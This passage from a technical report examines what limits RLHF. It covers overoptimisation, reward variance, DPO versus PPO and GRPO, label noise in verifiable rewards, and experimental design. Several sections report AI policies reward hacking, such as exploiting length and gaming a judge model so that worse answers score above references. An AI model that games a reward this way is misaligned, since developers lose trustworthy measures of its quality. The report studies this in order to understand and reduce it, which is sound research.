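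The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well. But the form they had used for best-of-n, a quadratic in the square root of KL, fitted about equally well. The curves therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show which formula is right.

Length was one feature the policies exploited. It explained more of the variation in DPO's implicit reward in small models and in models that had stayed close to the reference. A length penalty changed how win rate varied with KL but did not stop win rate from eventually declining.

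### Accurate rewards that train slowly

With policy-gradient methods, even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can cause poor results, because training may be too slow. The gradient of the expected reward is the average of (r − r̄) · ∇ log π over the policy's responses, where r̄ is their average reward. Its size is at most

√Var(r) · √E[ ‖∇ log π‖² ]

If all the likely responses have similar rewards, the gradient is small, whichever of them ranks first.

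A small gradient could in principle grow quickly once training begins. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that it doesn't. Let V be the variance of the reward over the starting policy's responses, averaged across the training prompts. The time until average reward on a given prompt has risen by a fixed amount is at least

C · V^(−1/3)

This applies to both true utility and the proxy reward. The constant C depends on the size of the rise, the value of β, the maximum response length and how much the network's outputs change when its parameters change. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

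Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often. A reward model that scores them 1 and 0 has a variance of 0.25, while one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 has a variance of 0.0001. Both rank the pair correctly, but the minimum training time is about 14 times longer with the second model. Training can take longer than the minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

Multiplying every reward by 50 would solve the problem here, though the developer would also need a β 50 times larger to keep the same balance with the KL penalty. Rescaling helps less when a reward model separates good responses from terrible ones that the policy never gives, but barely distinguishes between the responses it is likely to give. A reward model that suits one policy can therefore be nearly useless for another. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every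 response. They also show that, in this setting, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a very high score to one good response.

To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO. A strong reward model played the part of the human. The researchers trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset, and also made a compressed version of the gold reward that kept its rankings but shrank many of the differences. They put all the rewards on a common scale. The table shows three of the proxies and the two perfectly accurate rewards:

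| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on policy's responses | Accuracy on public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on a proxy could raise the gold score faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the proxies' gains levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

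After one epoch, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow. In a test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but not in the gold score, because it was inaccurate.

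In the earlier breakdown, slow training is optimiser error, but a developer could reduce it by changing the reward model. Some algorithms are also less affected by it. Best-of-n uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small reward differences within a group, and the theorem about the plain objective doesn't account for this. But Razin and colleagues used GRPO in additional tests of how reward models suit different policies, and report that the theory's implications hold for it in practice.

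### Is on-policy sampling feedback or optimisation?

On-policy sampling, which means training on the current policy's responses, is hard to classify as part of either human feedback or reinforcement learning optimisation. Tang and colleagues' replay experiment shows that an online run is equivalent to training on a particular dataset in a particular order, but a developer can't assemble that dataset without first running the online algorithm.

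One workable way to classify a change is by the source of its new labels. It counts as feedback if people judge the new responses, and as optimisation if an existing reward model scores them, because the model's scores depend entirely on labels the developer already had. Sampling can show which responses the reward model scores highly, but not whether people would agree with those scores.

By this rule, replacing offline DPO with PPO or online DPO is a change in optimisation. So is switching to the iterative DPO that Xu and colleagues used on the assistant and safety tasks. In a simulation, the gold model takes the place of people, so its labels on new responses count as feedback. Razin and colleagues' proxies therefore differed in feedback, because the gold model had labelled more of the policy's own responses for some proxies than for others.

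The rule classifies what a developer changes, which may differ from the kind of error the change reduces. For example, Swamy and colleagues changed the optimisation by moving from offline to online DPO, but if their explanation is correct, most of the benefit came from lower estimation error.

Programming tasks don't fit the rule neatly, because the test cases are both an existing scorer and the standard of correctness. Collecting human labels on the current policy's responses is also a mixed case, because some of the improvement may come from training on those responses, whoever labels them. To estimate how much, a developer could have the old reward model label the same responses and train a second policy on its labels.

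## Studies that varied data, reward model and algorithm

Most of the experiments described so far changed only one stage of RLHF. Their results are hard to rank because they use different measures, such as win rate on Reddit summaries and safety in a chatbot. A few studies have changed the data, the reward model and the algorithm within a single pipeline and scored every version on the same tests.

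### Four changes to one model

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made an unusually broad comparison of this kind. They started with TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 whose only fine-tuning was supervised. They tested each model on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model averaged 56.8 across the categories.

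The first experiment compared 14 sets of preference data by training the model on each with DPO. People had labelled some of the sets, language models had labelled others, and a few came from votes on websites such as Reddit. The model's average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The best set was a version of UltraFeedback with about 61,000 comparisons, in which GPT-4 had scored several qualities of each response separately.

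Next, they trained with PPO on five of the datasets, fitting each reward model to the same comparisons that DPO had used. PPO beat DPO on all five, by 0.7 points on average and by 1.2 on UltraFeedback. They then kept PPO and UltraFeedback but replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion. Finally, they mixed thousands of maths and coding prompts into the ones PPO trained on. They also took a smaller model, based on Llama 3, through the same steps:

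| Training | Llama 2, 13B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8 | 61.3 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 (+4.2) | 64.1 (+2.8) |
| PPO instead of DPO | 62.2 (+1.2) | 64.9 (+0.8) |
| 70B reward model | 62.8 (+0.6) | 65.8 (+0.9) |
| More maths and coding prompts | 62.4 (−0.4) | 58.9 (−6.9) |

Ivison and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preference data matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. This doesn't establish that human feedback is the bottleneck, because it is doubtful that the ranking holds generally or that better data means better human judgement.

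### What the ranking rests on

The 4.2 points in the second row are the gain over no preference training, so they include whatever DPO would have added with ordinary data. The median dataset reached 57.2, so moving from typical data to the best data added 3.8 points. This comparison still favours data, because the researchers could pick the best of 14 datasets but only the better of two algorithms. Nectar, the best dataset from any other source, reached 59.2. UltraFeedback beat it by 1.8 points, not far above the 1.2 that PPO added.

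Two sets of votes from Chatbot Arena gave the lowest averages, 54.7 and 51.5, largely because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the first and to 58.1 with the second. If safety had stayed at 91.8, the averages would have been 58.8 and 57.2, both above the starting model's. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. For a developer who wants a cautious model, this is a failure of the feedback, but it comes from the voters' preferences rather than from careless judging.

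The Chatbot Arena data also accounts for PPO's average lead of 2.3 points over DPO on safety. PPO was 12.1 points ahead on that data, but the two algorithms were within a point of each other on each of the other four datasets.

The datasets also differ in many ways at once. Moving from StackExchange to UltraFeedback changes the prompts, the writers of the responses, the judges and the number of comparisons. A few of the paper's results come closer to changing one ingredient at a time:

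| Ingredient | Comparison (DPO) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | UltraFeedback, overall score → average of separate scores | 60.3 → 61.0 |
| Number of comparisons | StackExchange, 61,000 → 500,000 | 56.7 → 57.8 |
| Writers of the responses | UltraFeedback subsets, weak → middling → strong models | 57.5 → 58.1 → 57.3 |

Each of these changes moved the average by about a point or less, roughly as much as the choice of algorithm did. The large effect of "data" may therefore be the sum of several modest effects. It may also come from something these comparisons leave out, such as the variety of prompts. No model trained on a part of UltraFeedback with prompts from a single source scored above 58.9, but these parts were also much smaller than the full set.

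The best dataset, UltraFeedback, contained no human judgements, which complicates the second condition. Among the human-labelled datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF gave the highest average, 58.1. Two datasets from the AlpacaFarm project allow a closer comparison. The one labelled by people reached 56.2 and the one labelled by GPT-4 reached 56.9, but GPT-4's was twice as large. Part of UltraFeedback's lead may also come from the tests. GPT-4 labelled its data, and AlpacaEval, which supplies two of the three instruction-following benchmarks, measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers. When Ivison and colleagues lowered β, which let the policy follow GPT-4's preferences further, its score on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising while its maths got worse.

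Some evidence suggests that better human feedback helps. Training on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated several qualities separately, gave a score of 58.0 with about 9,000 comparisons, almost as high as HH-RLHF gave with 17 times as many. The two datasets again differ in more than their labels, but separate scores had a similar effect in UltraFeedback.

The smaller differences in the ranking are close to the noise. Ivison and colleagues report an average of 62.2 for PPO on UltraFeedback in their main results and 61.7 in a later test that they describe as using the same set-up. They don't explain the half-point gap, which is almost as large as the gain from the 70-billion-parameter reward model. PPO's advantage over DPO is better supported, since it appeared on all five datasets and passed a significance test.

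On Llama 3, the algorithm and the reward model swap places in the ranking, although the gap between them is only 0.1. (The paper's text says that DPO did better than PPO on this model, but its table shows the reverse.) The extra maths and coding prompts lowered the reasoning score far more than before, from 60.8 to 40.6. Prompts come last only because the ranking counts gains, and on Llama 3 a bad choice of prompts lost more than all the preference training had added.

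Cost also matters if the bottleneck is the stage where spending helps most. With UltraFeedback, PPO took about three days on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, while DPO took nine hours. UltraFeedback was free to download, so a developer with a poor dataset should have switched to it first, but a developer already using it had nothing more to gain from that step.

### Better reward models, slightly better policies

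The most puzzling result in the study is how little the better reward models helped PPO. When Ivison and colleagues used them to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting model, the 70-billion-parameter one raised the average score by 10.3 points and the 13-billion-parameter one by 5.8, counting only the eight benchmarks that require longer answers. When PPO trained on their scores instead, the larger reward model's advantage shrank to 0.6 points.

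On the school maths problems of GSM8K, much of the larger reward model's advantage in picking answers carried over to PPO training. The larger model raised accuracy from 60.5% to 67.0% when used to pick answers and from 53.0% to 58.0% when used for PPO training. The advantage did not carry over on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning puzzles. Picking answers with the larger model raised accuracy from 50.0% to 59.9%, but the category averages imply that the PPO policy's accuracy fell from about 51% to 50%.

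This looks like optimiser error, because the reward model could be used to select better answers than the PPO-trained policy usually gave, but the choice of prompts could also explain it. PPO can only make use of the reward model's scores on puzzles if it trains on similar puzzles, and UltraFeedback may contain few of them. Results on GSM8K support this second explanation. When PPO used prompts from that benchmark's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the score rose to 62%, from 46% before preference training.

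Ivison and colleagues found that the larger reward model tolerated a weaker KL penalty, so they set the penalty coefficient β to 0.0325 with it and 0.05 with the smaller one. The 0.6-point gain therefore reflects both a better reward model and a weaker penalty. Keeping β fixed would have hidden part of the better reward model's benefit.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap later that year. Using reward models to choose among a policy's answers improved reasoning scores much more than training the policy with them did. The study trained more than 20 models from the GLM family on a mixture of chat, maths and code, and its reward models learned from both preferences and correctness labels.

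For a policy with 9 billion parameters, they also compared PPO with GRPO. These are the averages on five benchmarks, where the model scored 50.7 before reinforcement learning:

| Responses per prompt | Reward model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9B | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 16 | 9B | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 16 | 32B | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Changing the algorithm moved the average by at most 0.3 points, while the larger reward model added between 0.6 and 1.6. In the Llama 2 experiments, by contrast, the algorithm mattered more than the reward model. But the comparison of algorithms is narrower here, because PPO and GRPO both train on the policy's own responses, whereas DPO does not. More responses per prompt helped mainly when the reward model was small, so the gains from more responses and from a larger reward model depended on each other.

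On a general chat benchmark, policies trained with a smaller reward model did better than those trained with a larger one. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the preference labels.

Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning fell from 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for the 200-billion-parameter policy. Hou and colleagues considered inaccurate rewards and poor optimisation as possible causes, but their experiments can't distinguish between them. A strong model also has less room to improve on a fixed benchmark.

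### Prompts that the reward can judge

Developers can generate or collect prompts far more cheaply than human judgements, so adding prompts would be an inexpensive way to improve RLHF if a shortage of them were the limit. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether more prompts helped at ByteDance, using models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. They added five million new prompts to an original million and trained with PPO, but performance did not improve. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

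Their main reward came from a language model that compared each response with a reference answer and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For other tasks, an ordinary reward model chose the reference from several responses by the fine-tuned model, taking the one it scored highest. For some tasks, separate programs checked the responses directly, for example by running code.

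The policy's responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which would mean they were better than the reference responses. But the researchers read them and found that many were worse and had scored well through reward hacking. Hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores. Most of the extra prompts had therefore given the policy more opportunities to exploit the reward.

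Shen and colleagues responded by keeping only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. They also started training on coding, then added maths, and later everything else. Together, these changes raised the score by 1.1 points over PPO on the original million prompts. They picked each run's best checkpoint using the same test set, so the gain is not a fully independent measurement.

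Selecting prompts is a change in optimisation under the previous section's rule, because nobody judges any new responses. But if Shen and colleagues are right, it helps because the policy trains less on prompts where the reward is wrong. A more accurate reward might have made the selection unnecessary.

The same idea may explain why more maths and coding helped here but not in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. Their learned reward models scored maths without a correct answer for comparison, and the weaker ones did badly on prompts unlike their training data. In the ByteDance experiments, programs and known answers supplied the reward. Shen and colleagues report that hacking was rarest with programs, more common when the language model had a correct answer for reference, and most common when it had only a chosen response.

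They regard the loss of variety in the policy's responses as a second bottleneck. Entropy, which measures this variety, fell continuously during training. New labels can correct a reward that the policy has learned to exploit, but they can't restore responses that it no longer gives. Similar responses also get similar rewards, and Razin and colleagues showed that this slows policy-gradient methods even when the feedback is perfect. However, entropy also falls when a policy stops giving bad answers, so a fall in entropy while scores stalled doesn't prove that the loss of variety caused the stall.

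Shen and colleagues also found that their trained policy was only about as good as the best of five responses from the fine-tuned model. Extensive training had therefore achieved about as much as a small amount of selection, since picking the best of five corresponds to a KL divergence of just 0.8.

### Whether the winners matter more than the losers

A preference dataset contains responses as well as judgements, and a developer could improve the responses without consulting new judges. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), Pan, Cai and colleagues argue that DPO's performance depends largely on the quality of the preferred responses and much less on that of the rejected ones.

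Their theory assumes that, for each prompt, winners and losers come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l. Given two responses, the odds that the first is the winner are then π_w(y₁) · π_l(y₂) to π_w(y₂) · π_l(y₁). The DPO loss is smallest when the policy's implied rewards predict exactly these odds. This requires β log(π/π_ref) to equal log(π_w/π_l) plus a constant, so

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [ π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) ]^(1/β)

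The result does not depend on the Bradley–Terry assumption. If β = 1 and the losing responses are typical of the reference model, π_ref and π_l cancel, so the policy only imitates the winning responses and cannot be better than they are.

Suppose the reference model's responses are 10% excellent, 40% adequate and 50% poor, and the rejected responses in the preference data have the same mixture. If the preferred responses are 30% excellent, 69% adequate and 1% poor, the trained policy will give excellent responses 30% of the time. Replacing adequate preferred responses with excellent ones until 60% are excellent raises the policy's rate of excellent responses to 60%. Replacing one kind of poor rejected response with another changes little, because poor responses are rare among the preferred ones.

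But the formula treats winners and losers symmetrically. If the developer keeps the original winners but replaces half of the excellent responses among the losers with adequate ones, reducing the excellent share from 10% to 5%, the policy's share of excellent responses rises from 30% to 49%. Losing responses matter less only if they differ mainly in ways that are rare among the winners.

Pan and colleagues varied the preferred and rejected responses separately. They report that better preferred responses consistently improved the policy, while changing the rejected ones had little effect. Improving the preferred responses still helped when they kept the quality gap within each pair constant.

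Two earlier results fit poorly with this. Ivison and colleagues saw almost no difference between training on responses from weak models and training on responses from strong ones, even though GPT-4 had rated the strong models far higher. Tang and colleagues gained little from training an offline policy on a better policy's responses. Neither study isolates the effect of better preferred responses, because both changed the rejected responses too. Strong models' responses may also resemble each other more, which would leave DPO less contrast to learn from.

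Contrary to another of the paper's theorems, DPO can change the probability of a response outside the data, because a language model's probabilities must sum to 1 and its responses share parameters. Xu and colleagues had already seen DPO double the probability of a response that was missing from the data. But nothing in the loss specifically favours a good response that the data leave out, so any increase in its probability is accidental.

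### Raters, scales and votes

Few studies have varied both the human feedback and the optimiser. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and raters disagreed on roughly 85% of them.

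The researchers trained seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters on different versions of these ratings. GPT-4o mini then scored the models' answers; its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The table gives the reduction in toxicity compared with no training, averaged across the models:

| What changed | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five-point 0.242, three-point 0.225, two-point 0.198 |
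| Handling of disagreement | All ratings kept 0.242, average 0.229, majority vote 0.158, one rater at random 0.146, unanimous ratings only 0.039 |
| Algorithm, training on toxicity and emotional awareness together | DPO 0.159, GRPO 0.020 |

The choice of raters had a smaller effect. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. These differences reflect whose judgement the models follow and do not show that one group judged better. GPT-4o mini scored the models on emotional awareness, so those results also depend on its standard for that trait.

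Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information and that majority voting discards it. But the methods of handling disagreement also leave different amounts of data. Raters agreed completely on only about 15% of responses, so the unanimous set can contain only about 260 of the 1,761, and its poor result may reflect its small size. The two-point scale also lost data because the researchers dropped neutral ratings.

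Comparing averaging with picking a rater at random is fairer, because both leave one rating per response. Averaging did much better, 0.229 against 0.146. This could be because minority views matter, or just because an average of three ratings contains less random error than a single rating. Majority voting should also reduce random error, yet it did barely better than the random choice. But with three raters and five options there is often no majority, and a vote doesn't reflect whether the outvoted rater disagreed by one point or by four.

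DPO outperformed GRPO in this comparison, whereas Ivison and colleagues found that online training outperformed offline training. Both algorithms started from the same ratings, but GRPO also has to score new responses that nobody rated. Its result therefore depends on how well a few thousand ratings generalise, as well as on the algorithm. With so little data, DPO may win because it avoids an unreliable reward, even if GRPO is the better optimiser.

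### The same optimisers with checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a natural comparison for RLHF. It uses GRPO or similar algorithms, but a program supplies the reward by comparing the model's answer with a known one. These algorithms have successfully trained models to solve maths and coding problems, which suggests that they can produce large gains when the reward is accurate. If optimisation were the main limit on RLHF, we would expect them to struggle with these problems too.

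An accurate reward still depends on an accurate answer key. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) describes several studies that had claimed the key's accuracy hardly matters. It cites *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025), which reported that on MATH-500, a test of competition maths, a model trained entirely on wrong answers scored within 5 points of one trained on correct answers. It also cites a 2025 paper by Lv and colleagues, in which training still worked when up to 40% of rewards were flipped at random.

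Zhu and Kang found that many of the "wrong" answers in the first study's data were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the checking program didn't recognise a correct answer in a different format. They used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection to remove these answers, which made up 16.4% of the data. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the rest.

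After training on only wrong answers, the model's accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the expected format. Training on randomly chosen answers lowered accuracy further, to below its level before training. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

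The mislabelled answers may not explain the whole disagreement with Shao and colleagues. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by a little over 3 points when half the answers were wrong and by 9 when all were. If the loss grew at a constant rate between 50% and 100% wrong answers, 16% of the answers would account for about 2 points, or half of the difference between the two studies. The rate could be higher near 100%, where a few correct answers may be especially valuable.

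Zhu and Kang object to the second claim because flipping rewards at random doesn't resemble real annotation errors. If 40% of verdicts flip, a correct answer earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4. Training still favours the correct answer, though with a fifth of the usual difference in reward. When the answer key is wrong, the correct answer earns 0 every time and one particular wrong answer earns 1. Both sides can therefore be right, one about random error and the other about systematic error. The same distinction applies to human raters.

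### Correcting the labels or changing the algorithm

The study also compared better labels with better algorithms. With half the answers wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five newer variants of GRPO, including one designed to correct for noisy rewards. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct answers.

The researchers then studied real human errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions that models translate into database queries, with answers written by people. They checked 600 examples and had to correct 372 (62%). They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions. Correcting the answers raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The algorithm designed to handle noise gave no consistent improvement on the original version.

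This is strong evidence that the labels were the bottleneck in that setting, since the questions, models and optimiser stayed the same. But an error rate of 62% is extreme, and there was much less to gain from cleaning the labels in the maths experiments, where the rate was 10%. The noise-correcting algorithm also assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, which isn't true of human errors. An algorithm that could identify which questions were likely to be mislabelled might do better.

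It would be a mistake to carry these numbers over to RLHF, because the settings differ in much more than the accuracy of the reward:

- **What the reward measures.** A maths test asks for the same thing as a correct answer key. In RLHF, even a perfect prediction of raters' choices can miss the target utility.
- **How errors spread.** A wrong entry in an answer key directly affects one question. A reward model that overvalues length can raise the scores of long answers to every prompt, and the policy can keep gaining by making them longer.
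- **What the model already knows.** Rewarding the format alone did as well as training on wrong answers, so some gains come from presenting existing knowledge in the expected form. That can make a poor answer key look harmless.
- **How training runs.** Zhu and Kang drew 16 responses to each question, and the GRPO objective they describe has no KL penalty. Rewards were simply right or wrong in the maths experiments, so a question the model always or never solved taught it nothing.

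Ackermann and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, described earlier, avoid most of these differences because they trained the policy on the same kind of maths problems with either a rule or an AI judge as the reward. Gradient regularisation raised accuracy far more with the judge than with the rule, so the better optimisation method helped more when a poor reward created the need for it.

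## Designing experiments that separate the causes

Researchers often judge how much a stage matters by improving it and leaving everything else alone. In RLHF this can mislead them about both the size of the stage's effect and whether it helps or hurts, because the value of more optimisation depends on the quality of the reward.

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt. The reference model gives them with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and their true values are 0, 1 and −2. A flawed reward model scores them 0, 1 and 4, so it badly overrates the rare third response. Before training, the average true value is 0.47. After training to the exact solution, it is:

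| | β = 3 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | 0.498 | 0.101 |
| Correct reward | 0.567 | 0.725 |

A developer who starts with the flawed reward at β = 3 and tries one change at a time will find that correcting the reward adds 0.07 and lowering β to 1 subtracts 0.40. Adding these effects gives a predicted loss of 0.33 from making both changes, but making both produces a gain of 0.23. A second developer who starts with the same flawed reward at β = 1 will find that correcting it adds 0.62, nine times as much as the first developer found.

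Averaging the effects doesn't help much. On average, correcting the reward adds 0.35 and lowering β subtracts 0.12, but neither developer would see those numbers. The developers need all four cells to discover that the benefit of one change depends on whether the other is also made, which statisticians call an interaction.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) compared two ways of choosing prompts for DPO, one based on how much preferences vary among a prompt's responses and the other on the gap between their rewards. Choosing by preference variance did better, and its lead widened significantly when the choice relied on a less reliable reward model with 1 billion parameters. A study that used only a good reward model would have shown a smaller difference.

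### Replacing one stage with an ideal version

A developer can test a stage directly by replacing it with something close to perfect and rerunning every later stage. To estimate target error, the developer can have people with more time and better tools label the same pairs of responses, then fit a reward model of the same size to the new labels and train with the same optimiser. The gain measures target error if the old and new labels differ only in what the labellers favour.

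Better-informed people also tend to judge more consistently, so part of the gain may come from lower estimation error. The developer can correct for this by flipping some of the new labels at random until they are as inconsistent as the old ones.

Estimation error is easiest to isolate in a gold-reward simulation, where a developer can train one policy on the proxy reward and another directly on the gold reward. With human feedback, the closest substitute is to collect many more labels. This assumes that the reward model is flexible enough to benefit from them, and that they cover the responses the policy will produce during training.

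Deliberately adding noise to the labels can show how much random error matters. If a developer flips 25% of the labels at random, a response that won 60% of its comparisons will win only 55%. This halves its lead over an even split, so detecting that lead takes about four times as many labels. If quadrupling the labels restores the quality of the trained policy, random error alone explains the damage from the flips.

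The value of a set of labels also depends on which pairs are labelled, not just how many. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) varied the choice of pairs in simulations with a known reward, keeping the number of labels fixed. When the reference model strongly favoured some responses and rewards differed little, concentrating on the most likely responses worked badly, and choosing pairs for the information they would provide produced much better policies. An experiment comparing groups of annotators should therefore give every group the same pairs.

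Liu and colleagues choose pairs and annotators jointly, modelling each annotator with a separate sharpness k. Sending the hardest pairs to the sharpest annotators may be efficient, but it makes annotator quality hard to distinguish from pair difficulty. Assigning pairs at random, with several annotators judging some of the same pairs, avoids this confusion.

A developer can test a rule for pooling people's preferences without collecting new labels if the dataset records who made each choice. They can fit a Bradley–Terry reward model and a Nash policy to the same comparisons, then measure how much each person values each result. Grading by majority vote would favour rules that follow the majority, so the test needs separate information about how strong people's preferences are.

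Whichever replacement the developer tests, they have to train a policy and grade it, because the reward model's accuracy alone cannot show how well the policy will perform. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which develops a method for choosing comparisons, leaves open how the reward model's performance eventually affects the trained language model.

### Testing the optimiser on its own task

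To compare optimisers, a developer can keep the reward model fixed and train one policy with each optimiser, for example PPO and GRPO. The developer then scores each policy on the objective it was trained on, which is proxy reward minus the KL penalty, and on true quality. If a new optimiser improves the objective but lowers quality, the optimiser is working and the problem is the reward. DPO can't be compared this way because it doesn't use the reward model.

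The developer can also estimate how far a policy is from the exact solution without finding a better optimiser. As derived at the start of this report, the highest possible value of the objective on a prompt is β log Z, and a policy falls short of it by β · KL(π ‖ π_r̂). Z is the average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference model's responses, so the developer can estimate Z by sampling those responses.

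With the flawed reward above and β = 1, the maximum objective is 0.87. A policy with an average proxy reward of 1.20 and a KL divergence of 0.45 has an objective of 0.75, so its optimiser fell short by 0.12. However, if the maximum is estimated from a sample of 50 responses, there is a 61% chance that the sample misses the third response. The estimate would then be about 0.62, and the policy's objective would appear to exceed the maximum.

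Aouad and colleagues used 8,192 responses per prompt, which makes such gaps less likely. They approximated the exact solution by weighting each response in the pool in proportion to exp(r̂/β) and averaging the gold rewards. Like best-of-n sampling, this method removes nearly all training error, but it relies on the pool containing every response that matters. A response that the reference model gives once in a million attempts has less than a 1% chance of appearing among 8,192, but training might make it common. A policy may do worse than the reweighted pool because its optimiser is poor or because training has reinforced an exploit that is missing from the pool. The two scores described above help distinguish these cases.

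### Choosing β and matching the policies

The same β does not mean the same amount of optimisation. In the three-response example at β = 1, the flawed reward moves the policy to a KL divergence of 0.61, while the correct reward moves it only to 0.12. How much the correct reward is worth therefore depends on what the developer holds equal:

| Basis of comparison | Flawed reward | Correct reward | Gain |
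|---|---|---|---|
| Both at β = 1 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both at a KL divergence of 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Each at its best β, down to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

The last row is the most relevant to someone deciding what to spend money on, because a developer who got a better reward would choose a new β for it. The flawed reward works best at about β = 3.3, whereas the correct one keeps improving as β falls.

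Other settings also need to be tuned for each method. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) tested two methods that add ratings to DPO, each with its own coefficient. With both coefficients set to 1, the methods had win rates of 2.4% and 11.7%, so one seemed far better. After tuning, they reached 23.5% and 23.4%. The best values were different for another family of models, which the paper's theory did not predict.

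Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of several relatives of DPO. After tuning, many of the methods' reported advantages disappeared, and every method did about as well as DPO or worse. Performance still depended on whether the loss compared the two responses with each other or scored each one separately. Without this tuning, a lucky setting could easily have been mistaken for a better algorithm.

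A full search over β and learning rate takes a lot of compute. *Pre-DPO* (2025) reduced this by searching over β at one learning rate, then searching over learning rates with the two best β values. Its method generally needed a larger β than DPO, so using the same β for both would have put one at a disadvantage. The shortcut can miss a β that works well only at a learning rate left out of the first search.

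Matching policies by KL divergence works well for comparing different settings of one optimiser, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare how much different optimisers have optimised. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which raises KL without any gain, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. If both optimisers use the same reward model, a developer can instead compare their true quality at equal proxy reward. This doesn't work across reward models, because a score of 2 from one need not mean the same as a score of 2 from another.

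Neither rule accounts for cost. Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence and chose not to make computation a main factor, although online training needs more of it. A developer with a fixed budget would also want to know what offline training could achieve for the price of online training.

### What artificial annotators leave out

Most controlled experiments use the same gold reward model or language model both to label the data and to grade the results, which removes most target error. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. These experiments can compare estimation error with optimiser error, but they cannot show whether either matters more than mistaken human judgements.

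Simulations that replace human raters with a gold reward model may also understate estimation error. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences that are too complex for the proxy to capture. Even so, the two language models may share blind spots that people don't have, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models could prevent simulated results from carrying over to real use.

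An artificial annotator can hide overoptimisation completely. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained policies on about 10,000 comparisons from each of three sources: crowdworkers, GPT-4 with a single prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose choices the researchers flipped 25% of the time. With the crowdworkers and the noisy pool, win rates eventually fell as the proxy reward rose, but with single-prompt GPT-4 they didn't, and best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO. When people supplied both the labels and the grades, PPO won 55% of comparisons with a reference model and best-of-1,024 won 51%.

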